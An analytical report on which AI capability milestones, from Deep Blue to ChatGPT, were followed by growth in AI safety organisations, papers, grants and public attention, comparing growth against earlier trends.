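# Why some AI milestones led to growth in AI safety work and others did not

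## The milestones compared and the field they may have changed

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over it. In 2000 the field had one small organisation, and by 2025 it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers. Accounts of that growth often attribute much of it to two advances in AI. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

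Other advances of similar importance do not have this reputation. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years. Over 3 million researchers use its database of predictions, according to DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) in *From games to biology and beyond*, and the work won him and his colleague John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize. Yet AlphaFold 2 seems to have brought few people and little money into AI safety. The online *Timeline of AI safety* lists OpenAI's language model GPT-3 among its highlights for 2020, but not AlphaFold 2.

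The same chronology has no entry for AlphaGo in 2016 either. Its entries for that year are grants, papers, conferences and a new research centre at Berkeley. A chronology of the field's own activities could easily miss an outside cause, so AlphaGo may still have had an effect. But its absence is a reason to check whether the milestones had the influence attributed to them before trying to explain that influence.

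### The field and its size

The size of the AI safety field depends on the definition. A broad definition covers any accident, misuse or other harm from AI, including biased hiring software and self-driving car crashes. But people often define the field, explicitly or implicitly, as dealing only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls this the "Catastrophic Conception" and finds it even in sources that start from the broad definition. The stories about AlphaGo and ChatGPT concern the field in this narrower sense, which consists of the people, organisations and funders working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of control over it.

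Before 2000, AI safety was a subject of novels, films and some scientific speculation, but it had no institutions. In July 2000, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It first aimed to create a friendly, self-improving AI and only later turned to reducing the risk of an unfriendly one. *Timeline of AI safety* shows a handful of organisations by the end of 2011, including the Future of Humanity Institute (2005) and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2011), with the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders.

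The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave the worry a wider readership in 2014, though Works in Progress' *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT* (2022) describes it as still a niche concern at the time. Ben Garfinkel, who entered the related field of AI governance around 2016, recalls in Anderljung and Garfinkel's *Fireside Chat* that almost no one was then working on AI safety.

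Formal research in the field stayed sparse for several more years. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed AI as an existential risk at any length, though they acknowledged a large body of informal writing. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described a "nascent research community" with no independent conference, although AI safety workshops were by then held regularly at the big AI meetings.

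Headcounts exist for the years after that. In 2022 the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers, with about 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy. By 2025 there were about 600 in technical research and 500 in the other group. These numbers are rough. They cover staff at organisations known for AI safety, so they miss researchers in universities and elsewhere who do the same work without the label, and probably a good deal of Chinese work. They also include some institutes that spend only part of their time on severe risks, but this overcount is probably smaller than the undercount.

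### Twelve milestones

A capability milestone is a dated, public demonstration that an AI system can do something no earlier system could. The twelve below run from 1997 to 2026.

| Milestone | Date | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | May 1997 | IBM's chess computer won a match against the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov. |
| Watson | February 2011 | IBM's question-answering computer beat the two most successful champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* |
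| AlexNet | 2012 | A program from the University of Toronto recognised the contents of photographs far more accurately than its rivals. |
| DeepMind's Atari player | December 2013 to February 2015 | A single learning method mastered a range of video games from the screen image and the score. |
| AlphaGo | March 2016 | DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI's language model continued a short prompt with paragraphs of mostly coherent English. |
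| GPT-3 | Mid-2020 | A much larger successor wrote prose that could pass for a person's, along with some computer code. |
| AlphaFold 2 | Late 2020 | DeepMind's program predicted the shapes of proteins, often about as accurately as laboratory methods. |
| Language-model results in mathematics | Mid-2022 | Google's model Minerva solved about half of a standard set of school competition problems. |
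| ChatGPT | November 2022 | OpenAI's chatbot answered questions, drafted text and corrected code in ordinary conversation. |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | July 2025 | AI systems reached the gold-medal standard on problems from the leading contest for school students. |
| Proofs of open problems | 2026 | AI systems settled mathematical questions that specialists had failed to answer. |

The two IBM machines were built by engineers for one contest each.

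Deep Blue relied on brute calculation. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the computer examined 200 million chess positions per second and won 3.5 to 2.5. Watson had to interpret questions in everyday English, including puns. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, the system ran hundreds of algorithms on each clue, scored the candidate answers, and pressed the buzzer only when its confidence was high enough, all in about three seconds.

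AlexNet, by contrast, was a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers until its outputs match a large set of examples. TechRepublic's *Computer History Museum Releases Original AlexNet Code* reports that in the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for only 15.3% of images. The runner-up's rate was about 26%.

DeepMind then combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that learned to play seven Atari games using only the pixels, the score and the list of possible moves. With the same design and settings for every game, it beat all earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three. A larger study followed in *Nature* in February 2015.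 AlphaGo added search, or looking ahead through possible moves. It first learned from games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself.

OpenAI's three entries, GPT-2, GPT-3 and the model behind ChatGPT, all learned to predict the next piece of text from large amounts of writing, and each was more capable than the last. OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2, which started an argument about when laboratories should publish. ChatGPT fits the definition of a milestone less well than the others because it ran on GPT-3.5, which was closely related to models OpenAI already offered to developers. Much of what was new was the conversational format and free access for anyone with an account.

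Comparing only AlphaGo and ChatGPT would be of little use, because any trait they share would look like a cause. Less celebrated milestones make it possible to test explanations. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 came from the same company, and GPT-3 and ChatGPT came from the same line of models, so a good explanation has to identify what differs within each pair. Deep Blue is a weaker test because it won three years before the first AI safety organisation existed, so its admirers had no such organisation to join or fund.

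### Triggering and ignored milestones

A milestone is "triggering" if AI safety work grew faster than its earlier trend afterward and evidence links that growth to the milestone. It is "ignored" if there was no visible growth above trend afterward, whatever its technical importance. A milestone followed by faster growth, but without evidence of a link, is neither. The definitions use the trend as a baseline because the field's technical headcount rose by roughly a fifth a year between 2010 and 2025, so some growth would follow almost any date.

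Safety work expanded in 2016, the year of the AlphaGo match, but several of the recorded causes came before the match, so the timing alone doesn't show that AlphaGo caused the growth. *Timeline of AI safety* dates Elon Musk's $10 million for safety grants to 2015, along with a first contribution and a report on AI risk from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Personal testimony is ambiguous too. Garfinkel mentions AlphaGo alongside *Superintelligence* when he describes the mood of 2016, but he attributes his own move to an interest in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, and to a researcher who happened to be hiring. AlphaGo may have made the job look more important, but he doesn't say so.

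Each milestone also needs two assessments, one of its effect on insiders and one of its effect on outsiders, because it can change the views of one group without changing the other's. Insiders are people who already worked on AI or AI safety when the milestone occurred. Outsiders are the general public, journalists, officials and researchers in other fields. AlexNet's creators presented their result at a specialist conference, and Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, reports that almost none of the leading computer vision papers had used neural networks before it and almost all of them did afterwards. Millions of television viewers watched Watson, but the size of that audience isn't evidence that AI researchers changed their minds.

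The two groups' responses would also look different. If insiders respond, AI researchers change topic and existing funders make larger grants. If outsiders respond, new recruits and donors enter the field and new government bodies appear. A single total for the field would not separate these changes.

### Six candidate explanations

Six factors might separate the triggering milestones from the ignored ones:

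- Public attention, meaning news coverage, searching and conversation outside the field, could reach future recruits and donors who had never heard of AI safety.
- Direct use, where ordinary people or outside researchers operate the system themselves, could persuade people whom reports of a distant experiment would not.
- Apparent generality, or how widely observers at the time thought the system or its method would apply, could decide whether an advance looks like a step towards human-level AI or a clever solution to one problem.
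- Surprise, measured against forecasts that people recorded beforehand, could make them think that dangerous systems will arrive sooner than they had assumed.
- Readiness, meaning that funders, trained people, organisations and worked-out arguments are already in place, could determine whether new interest turns into jobs and research.
- Credible warnings could tell people that an impressive result is also a reason for concern, especially when the person giving the warning has standing in AI.

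These factors overlap. A system that millions of people can use will attract news coverage, and coverage gives warnings a larger audience. ChatGPT plausibly had several of these factors, so although it is a dramatic case, it is a poor one for separating their effects.

### Spending on AI and public worry

An advance in AI can set off two other responses that are easy to mistake for growth in safety work. One is more spending on AI itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that developers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The safety workforce is small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A milestone could therefore double the number of safety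 researchers and still reduce their share of all AI work, if spending on capabilities rose faster. Triggering, as defined above, concerns the absolute amount of safety work, so a triggering milestone did not necessarily make the world safer on balance.

Safety work is harder to count at companies that also build AI systems. OpenAI's founding in 2015 appears in histories of AI safety, and OpenAI also built four of the systems that...

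 appear in the table: GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT and one of the models that reached Olympiad gold. A new hire or a new grant at such a company may count towards safety, capabilities or both, and outsiders often can't tell which.

The other response is public worry, which may not be about the dangers the field works on. During the AlphaGo match, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, wrote that AI researchers did not expect the program to lead soon to humanity's destruction, but that jobs were another matter. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control under malfunctions and labour-market disruption under systemic effects. Someone who fears for their job after watching a machine win at Go may vote differently or retrain, and never come across an AI safety organisation. Worry can also grow for years before anyone acts on it, so a poll taken after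 a milestone is at best indirect evidence that the field grew.

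## Whether the field grew faster after each milestone

The simplest way to check whether the field grew faster after a milestone is to project the earlier growth rate forward. If a quantity was N at the milestone and had been growing at a yearly rate g, its expected value t years later is N × (1 + g)^t. If the actual figure is well above that, the extra growth needs an explanation.

The comparison has to allow for a delay, and the right delay depends on what one counts. A researcher can post a preprint (a paper that reviewers have not yet assessed) within months of changing subject. A conference paper takes closer to a year, and a new organisation may take longer. Grants also take time to spend. The Future of Life Institute awarded a round of AI safety grants in 2015, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) assumes that the recipients spent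 nothing that year, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. The longest usable delay is about two years. Milestones came every year or two, so with a four-year window any burst of growth would follow several of them, and the test would be useless.

### Organisations and staff

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed count of the field and the source of the 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time workers. McAleese searched for AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, noted when each one started, and estimated its staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. He found 70 technical organisations and, in his first version, 45 non-technical ones working on policy, governance and advocacy, which he later revised to 49. An exponential curve fitted the technical side best, with organisations growing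 by 24% a year and staff by 21%. A straight line fitted the non-technical side well from 2010 to 2025, although growth picked up around 2023.

The staff curve is a poor guide to when growth happened because McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 staff for every year of its existence. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in 2010, its first year, and the same 30 in 2025. If an organisation tripled its staff in 2023, the curve doesn't show it. The curve counts new organisations and weights each one by its 2025 staff. When a reader objected that the figure of about 50 people for 2015 was too high, and guessed 30 at most, McAleese agreed. His earlier model, from 2022, assumed that every organisation grew steadily from its start, and it produced growth of 28% a year.

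Readers also thought the totals were too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that it had 18 technical staff, while the table listed 10. Another reader noticed that McAleese's figure for 2016 had risen from under 50 in the earlier version to over 100 in the new one, and suggested that the current total might be a similar undercount, with the true number 50 to 100% higher. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed the model, which accounts for some of the difference. The proportion of people missed has probably changed over time, which would distort comparisons between years. McAleese is most likely to miss people who do safety research in ordinary university departments, and their output has grown very fast.

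The founding years are more useful than the staff estimates. The table below counts them from the first version of McAleese's lists, leaving out a duplicate entry for Apart Research. Some organisations, such as OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, appear in both columns.

| Year founded | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 5 | 6 |
| 2016 | 5 | 2 |
| 2017 | 1 | 2 |
| 2018 | 2 | 4 |
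| 2019 | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 |

On the technical side, growth sped up in 2021, before ChatGPT. The number of organisations rose from 10 at the end of 2016 to 16 at the end of 2020, or about 12% a year. At that rate, two new ones would have appeared in 2021, but nine did. Another 14 followed in 2022, though OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November. Some employees of Conjecture, one of the 14, co-wrote Kirchner and colleagues' *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), which was submitted in June. The 2023 figure may be one too high because it includes METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, dates METR to 2022 under its earlier name, ARC Evals.

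After ChatGPT, the number of technical AI safety organisations kept growing at close to its long-run rate. There were 39 at the end of 2022, so McAleese's long-run rate of 24% a year implies about nine new ones in 2023 and 12 in 2024. The actual numbers were 10 and 15. Growth was much slower than in 2021 and 2022.

In the non-technical column, by contrast, growth sped up after 2022. Between the end of 2018 and the end of 2022 the number of organisations grew by about 16% a year. At that rate, four new ones would have appeared in 2023 and four or five in 2024. The actual numbers were seven and 11. The new organisations were also of kinds the field had mostly lacked, including government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union and campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI. The 11 include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older organisation that moved from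 research to advocacy in 2024, but growth was above the earlier rate even without it.

A list compiled in 2025 will tend to leave out organisations that had closed by then. Only three of the 70 technical rows have a closing date, which is suspiciously few for a young field that depends on grants. For their *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which covers research up to 2020, Riedel and Deibel listed 17 organisations with at least some focus on the safety of very advanced AI. Six of them, including Ought and the Median Group, are missing from McAleese's first version. Some may have closed and others may have fallen outside his definition, but either way his list has too few organisations for the early years.

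This bias makes growth look steeper than it was, and it could hide a burst of small organisations that started after AlphaGo and soon disappeared. It is unlikely to account for the break in 2021, a jump from three to nine, because an organisation from 2020 had only one more year in which to fail than one from 2021.

### Research papers

Papers better capture people who do safety research without joining a safety organisation. Researchers used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026. The model labelled 2,328 as AI safety, meaning work on advanced systems and misaligned behaviour. Fairness and ordinary reliability had separate labels.

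| Year | Safety papers | Safety's share of the total | Accepted papers on all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Submission deadlines determine which of these years could reflect ChatGPT. The ICLR deadline falls in the September or October before the conference, the ICML deadline around the end of January, and the NeurIPS deadline around May. Researchers therefore submitted their ICLR 2023 papers two months before ChatGPT came out. Those submitting to ICML 2023 had eight weeks after the release, enough to add an experiment but hardly enough to start a project. NeurIPS 2023 was the first of these conferences where a substantial response was possible,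 and 2024 was the first year when one was possible at all three.

The number of safety papers jumped in 2024, as expected from the deadlines. It had grown by about 36% a year from 2020 to 2022, and at that rate it would have reached 89 in 2024, but the actual number was 370. Starting the trend from 2019 raises the projection to about 147, which is generous because there were only nine papers that year. The growth of AI research explains little of the difference, since accepted papers of all kinds rose by 78% between 2022 and 2024, while safety papers increased nearly eightfold.

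Preprints appear without the conference delay, so a response to ChatGPT should show up in them a year earlier, and it does. A search in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* that counts each safety preprint once found 351 in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. AI research as a whole was also speeding up in these years. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports moderate growth at five large conferences from 2017 to 2021 and faster growth from 2022. Among preprints, *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that academic output in AI rose by about 19% in 2022 and 56% in 2023, while safety preprints rose by 22% and then 108%. Safety therefore grew at about the same rate as the rest of AI in 2022 and about twice as fast in 2023.

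The topics of safety papers also suggest that chatbots influenced the field. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classifies conference papers by topic, finds that robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Research on understanding models fell from 56% to 33%. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers that many early safety researchers worked on, fell from 18% to under 1%. *Whose Safety?* connects the growth of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), alignment training and safeguards to the deployment of chat models.

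This evidence doesn't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of what came right after it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and well-known researchers issued public warnings that spring, so anyone writing for a 2024 conference had seen all of it. Some of the increase is also surely due to relabeling. Someone who had spent years on attacks against image classifiers could switch to attacks on chatbots, call the work AI safety, and be counted as growth without having changed their reasons for doing it. A classifier given only titles and abstracts can't detect this. Still, it is hard to explain an increase this large by relabeling alone.

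On a broader definition that includes work on fairness and bias, safety research was already growing quickly before ChatGPT. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 and finds growth of 315% over the period, or about 33% a year. Those articles still made up only about 2% of AI research.

These series, by contrast, show little sign of growth after GPT-3. It appeared in mid-2020, so ICLR 2021 was the first conference for which researchers had time to respond, and safety's share stayed at 0.7% that year. Riedel and Deibel found that technical safety papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, though 2020 was too early for GPT-3 to have had much effect on publications. They could not explain the drop, but mention the pandemic, a move towards blog posts, and papers they had not yet found as possible reasons. The fall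 was much smaller, from 92 to 82, when they included papers from all organisations.

GPT-2's record is only superficially better. Safety papers rose from nine to 26 in the year after its release, but there is no earlier trend to compare that with. Also, the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness (making models withstand deliberately misleading inputs), which was already established before GPT-2.

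Safety organisations account for a shrinking share of the research. Five of the nine conference papers in 2019 had a tie to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did. The method misses perhaps a tenth of such ties, far too few to change the trend. The paper counts and the founding years are compatible because, after ChatGPT, many AI researchers took up safety topics where they already worked, while technical safety organisations kept growing in number at roughly the same rate as before. Most of the new authors probably already worked in AI, because few people could enter from another field and have a paper accepted at one of these conferences within 18 months.

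### Grants before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT does not appear to have led Open Philanthropy, long the field's main funder, to give more for technical safety. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* uses the foundation's grants database and leaves out grants for testing and benchmarking models. It finds that technical safety grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. Testing took up most of the 2024 technical total of $28 million. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* uses a different method and puts the foundation's peak in 2021, at $81.7 million. Both analyses place the peak before ChatGPT.

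*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates, however, that Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million to AI safety as a whole in 2024, out of about $111 million from all the sources it covers. The foundation gave about $46 million in 2023, so the drop in technical grants may partly reflect a change in what it chose to fund. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn largely finances, rose from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023, then fell to $24 million in 2024. Foundations often commit several years of money at once, and a single large grant can raise one year's total without any lasting change in funding.

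The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also makes the comparison harder. Its charitable fund had paid out at least $18.7 million for AI safety in 2022 before the company went bankrupt in November, the month ChatGPT was released. Total funding could therefore have fallen in 2023 even if other donors gave more.

Philanthropic grants for governance, the area where one would most expect an effect, grew faster before ChatGPT could have affected them than afterward. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, they nearly tripled from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022, then grew by about 80% to $18.4 million in 2023. The paper says that governance "exploded after ChatGPT", but this is hard to accept for grants, because philanthropists were already increasing their funding.

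The new government funding did not continue a comparable earlier trend, because governments had previously provided so little. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which later became the AI Security Institute. Canada, Australia and the European Union followed with their own programmes, and *Timeline of AI safety* lists the first international AI Safety Summit and the launch of the British and American institutes among the events of 2023. Announced budgets can differ from actual spending, so these sums don't belong in the same series as the grants.

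Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes a large influx of interested talent after ChatGPT and a shift in the field's attention from technical research to policy. It gives no numbers for the influx, but McAleese's counts are consistent with one. In 2022 he found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, and by 2025 there were over 300. Adding a label to a profile takes almost no effort, so this is better evidence of interest than of full-time work.

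### The years around AlphaGo

Spending on AI safety grew only slightly faster in 2016, the year of the AlphaGo match, than in 2015. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimates that it was $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. That is a rise of 87% in 2015 and 100% in 2016. If spending had grown by 87% again in 2016, it would have reached $6.15 million, about $0.4 million less than the estimate, and that difference is well within the error of such rough figures. The forecast for 2017 was below the 87% trend.

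Much of the extra money in 2016 also came from earlier decisions. Spending on university research rose from nothing to $1.22 million, mostly funded by the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants. Spending at company laboratories rose from $0.7 million to $1.6 million, and AlphaGo could have contributed to that increase. DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had joined late that year. The Centre gives no reason for the hiring and doesn't mention AlphaGo. It notes that several researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from nonprofits and universities, where salaries were lower, so spending rose faster than the number of researchers.

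Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants reached $43.2 million in 2017, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, but $30 million of that was one grant to OpenAI. The dataset's 2016 figure for the foundation, $6.56 million, is identical to the Centre's estimate for the entire field. This suggests a copying error, so the figure can't be used to judge the increase.

Five technical organisations have 2016 as their founding year, and one has 2017. OpenAI is one of the five, but it announced itself in December 2015, before the match. Three others are groups around individual researchers, so their founding years may only mark when those researchers entered the field. The fifth, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, opened with a large grant from Open Philanthropy.

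Publications didn't rise suddenly after AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol either. Kirchner and colleagues found fewer than 20 new articles on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. The later growth is partly an artefact, because one of their two main sources, the Alignment Forum, only opened in 2018. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that peer-reviewed safety papers have increased at a growing rate since 2016. It assumes that the development and deployment of deep learning is part of the cause, but that could refer to any progress since AlexNet, not AlphaGo in particular.

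Campos and Schiff put the turning point in 2015, with Musk's gift and the founding of OpenAI, and the spending figures support this. AlphaGo may have persuaded particular people, or helped those already persuaded recruit others, but the field's totals would look much the same without it.

### A verdict on each milestone

In the table below, "strong" means the field grew faster than its trend and evidence links that growth to the milestone. "Weak" means the timing fits but no evidence links the growth to the milestone, or another cause explains the growth about as well. "None" means the field did not grow faster than its trend, or the content of the new work points to a different cause.

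| Milestone | Insiders | Outsiders | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | None | None | The first AI safety organisation started three years later. |
| Watson | None | None | The field remained a handful of small groups. |
| AlexNet | Weak | None | Deep learning plausibly drew in researchers over time, but the institutes of 2012 and 2013 grew out of philosophy. |
| DeepMind's Atari player | Weak | Weak | Spending nearly doubled in 2015, but *Superintelligence* had appeared in 2014 and explains the new interest at least as well. |
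| AlphaGo | Weak | None | DeepMind hired safety researchers late in 2016, but total spending stayed close to its earlier trend. |
| GPT-2 | None | None | No technical organisation dates from 2019, and the new papers were mostly on older topics. |
| GPT-3 | Weak | None | New technical organisations tripled in 2021, but funding rose at the same time. |
| AlphaFold 2 | None | None | The growth of 2021 and 2022 had nothing to do with biology. |
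| Language-model results in mathematics | None | None | No change is visible between the growth already under way and ChatGPT. |
| ChatGPT | Strong | Strong | Safety papers multiplied and turned to chat models, and governments created new bodies. |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | None | None | Safety's share of papers grew by about 37% in 2026, after growing by about 46% in 2025. |
| Proofs of open problems | Too early | Too early | Almost all the available data predate them. |

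The evidence that GPT-3 sped up the field's growth is stronger than the evidence for AlphaGo. Former leaders of safety work at OpenAI, which had just built GPT-3, helped start Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and many of the new groups studied large language models. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants also rose from $5.5 million in 2020 to $19.4 million in 2021, and that money would probably have led to new organisations even without a new model.

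GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 appeared only about six months apart, so timing alone can't show which contributed more to the field's growth in 2021. The subject matter of the safety work is a reason to credit GPT-3 more. None of the technical organisations that started in 2021 or 2022 has biology as its main category in McAleese's table, and only three of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019 were about biological risk.

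## Public attention

Publicity is the most obvious explanation for the field's growth. A milestone makes the news, people who had thought little about AI start to think about it, and some begin to worry about its risks. A few of those go to work on safety, fund it or raise it in government. But people drop out at every step. Someone can follow a milestone closely and feel only admiration, or worry about loss of control and do nothing.

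Political scientists have studied the same process in other fields. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events, which are sudden events such as natural disasters and industrial accidents that push an issue onto the political agenda, change which issues dominate a policy area. They can also mobilise interest groups. The results vary a lot, as Birkland's book *After Disaster* shows by contrasting two American accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill caused highly visible damage, and the public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

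A second theory, the issue-attention cycle, describes how public interest changes over five stages. Downs (1972) proposed it in *Up and Down with Ecology*. At first only experts notice a problem. Then a crisis alarms the public, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and the issue receives only occasional, weaker attention for a long period. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organisational activity peaks during or immediately after the height of public concern.

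If publicity drives growth in AI safety work, milestones with very large audiences should expand the field, new organisations should appear within a year or two of a peak in public concern, and growth should be slow when few people are paying attention.

### Deep Blue and Watson

Deep Blue's 1997 match drew a large audience. IBM advertised it on more than 50 websites, and IBM's match site received about 4 million visits, according to the newspaper columnist Bob Brand. Alterio recalls in *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (2007) that the match put chess on the front pages of newspapers and the covers of magazines.

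Some of the coverage of Deep Blue was fearful. Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wrote of "the terrors to come" and was struck that the machine had "played like a human" in the second game. *Deep new* (Bory, 2019) finds that IBM and the broadcasters staged Deep Blue's chess match as a struggle between humankind and an obscure, humanlike opponent, while DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo's Go match as fruitful cooperation with a machine.

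Deep Blue drew a large audience and came with a menacing story, but no AI safety work followed. Publicity on this scale evidently wasn't enough to create a field, though this case can't show whether publicity helps one that already exists. Even the founders of the Singularity Institute at first wanted to build a self-improving AI, which suggests that Deep Blue had not frightened them.

Watson is a better test because a few safety organisations existed by 2011. Its three episodes of *Jeopardy!* averaged a national household rating of 7.9, according to Next TV's *Watson Wins 'Jeopardy!' and ratings*, meaning that about 8 in every 100 American households with a television were watching. Next TV's *IBM's Watson* compares an early average of 9.1 from large cities with 7.0 for the programme in February 2010. Watson therefore added perhaps 30% to the usual audience, and most viewers would probably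 have watched *Jeopardy!* anyway. The extra interest faded fast, with the national rating down to 5.7 two days after the last Watson episode.

Millions of people saw IBM's Watson beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but the field of AI safety stayed as small as before. One reason may be that the coverage soon turned to medicine. A 2013 *New York Times* article described how IBM had redirected Watson's technology towards helping doctors make diagnoses. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) quotes the article as an example of growing hope for AI in healthcare.

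### Fear of losing control in the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz's study is one of the few that cover a long enough period to check whether fear rose with AI milestones. They searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid online workers to label each paragraph's outlook and any specific hopes or fears in it, including the fear that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

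The share of AI articles that expressed this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the data, but the timing of the rise doesn't match the milestones well. AI coverage as a whole was at its lowest in 1995 and climbed steeply from late 2009, more than a year before Watson and about three years before AlexNet. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but they mention that neural networks had revived shortly before the climb. They also mention a front-page story, again shortly before the climb, about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists had discussed whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Their example from 2015 is about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's worries, not a new system. Deep Blue did affect what the articles discussed, since "chess" is among the words most associated with AI in the late 1990s, but Fast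 and Horvitz don't link it to any increase in fear.

The evidence is thin, however. The thirty years contain only 231 mentions of losing control, about eight a year, so a handful of articles could change a year's result. A paragraph also counted if only one of its three readers saw the fear in it. Fast and Horvitz found a similar upward trend in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, so the rise is less likely to be a quirk of one newspaper. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. The newspaper data stop about three months after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, too early to show the match's effect.

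### AlphaGo's audience and what governments did

AlphaGo's live audience was enormous, and most of it was in East Asia. Google estimated a total of 280 million viewers for the five games, including television and internet broadcasts in the Far East, according to Power's *The Power Report* (2016). That total counts people once for each game they watched, and the average per game was 56 million. By comparison, the audience on the match's YouTube channel peaked at just under 100,000 during the first game, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*.

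Google's account of the match says that tens of millions of people in China watched live streams and that a hashtag on the Chinese social network Weibo drew 200 million page views. For the United States, it mentions only a jump in searches for Go rules and Go boards. Caixin Global's *Kasparov-IBM Rivalry Reboots as Google Eyes Global Go Title* (2017) reports that Chinese newspapers, broadcasters and websites covered the match every day.

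The publicity explanation can be partly defended on geographical grounds. The safety organisations of 2016 were mostly in the United States and Britain, and few of the people who watched AlphaGo could easily have joined one. Perhaps AlphaGo would have led to more growth if Americans had cared as much about Go as Koreans did. But if publicity were the cause, some safety work would probably have started in Korea or China, where the best-documented responses were of a different kind.

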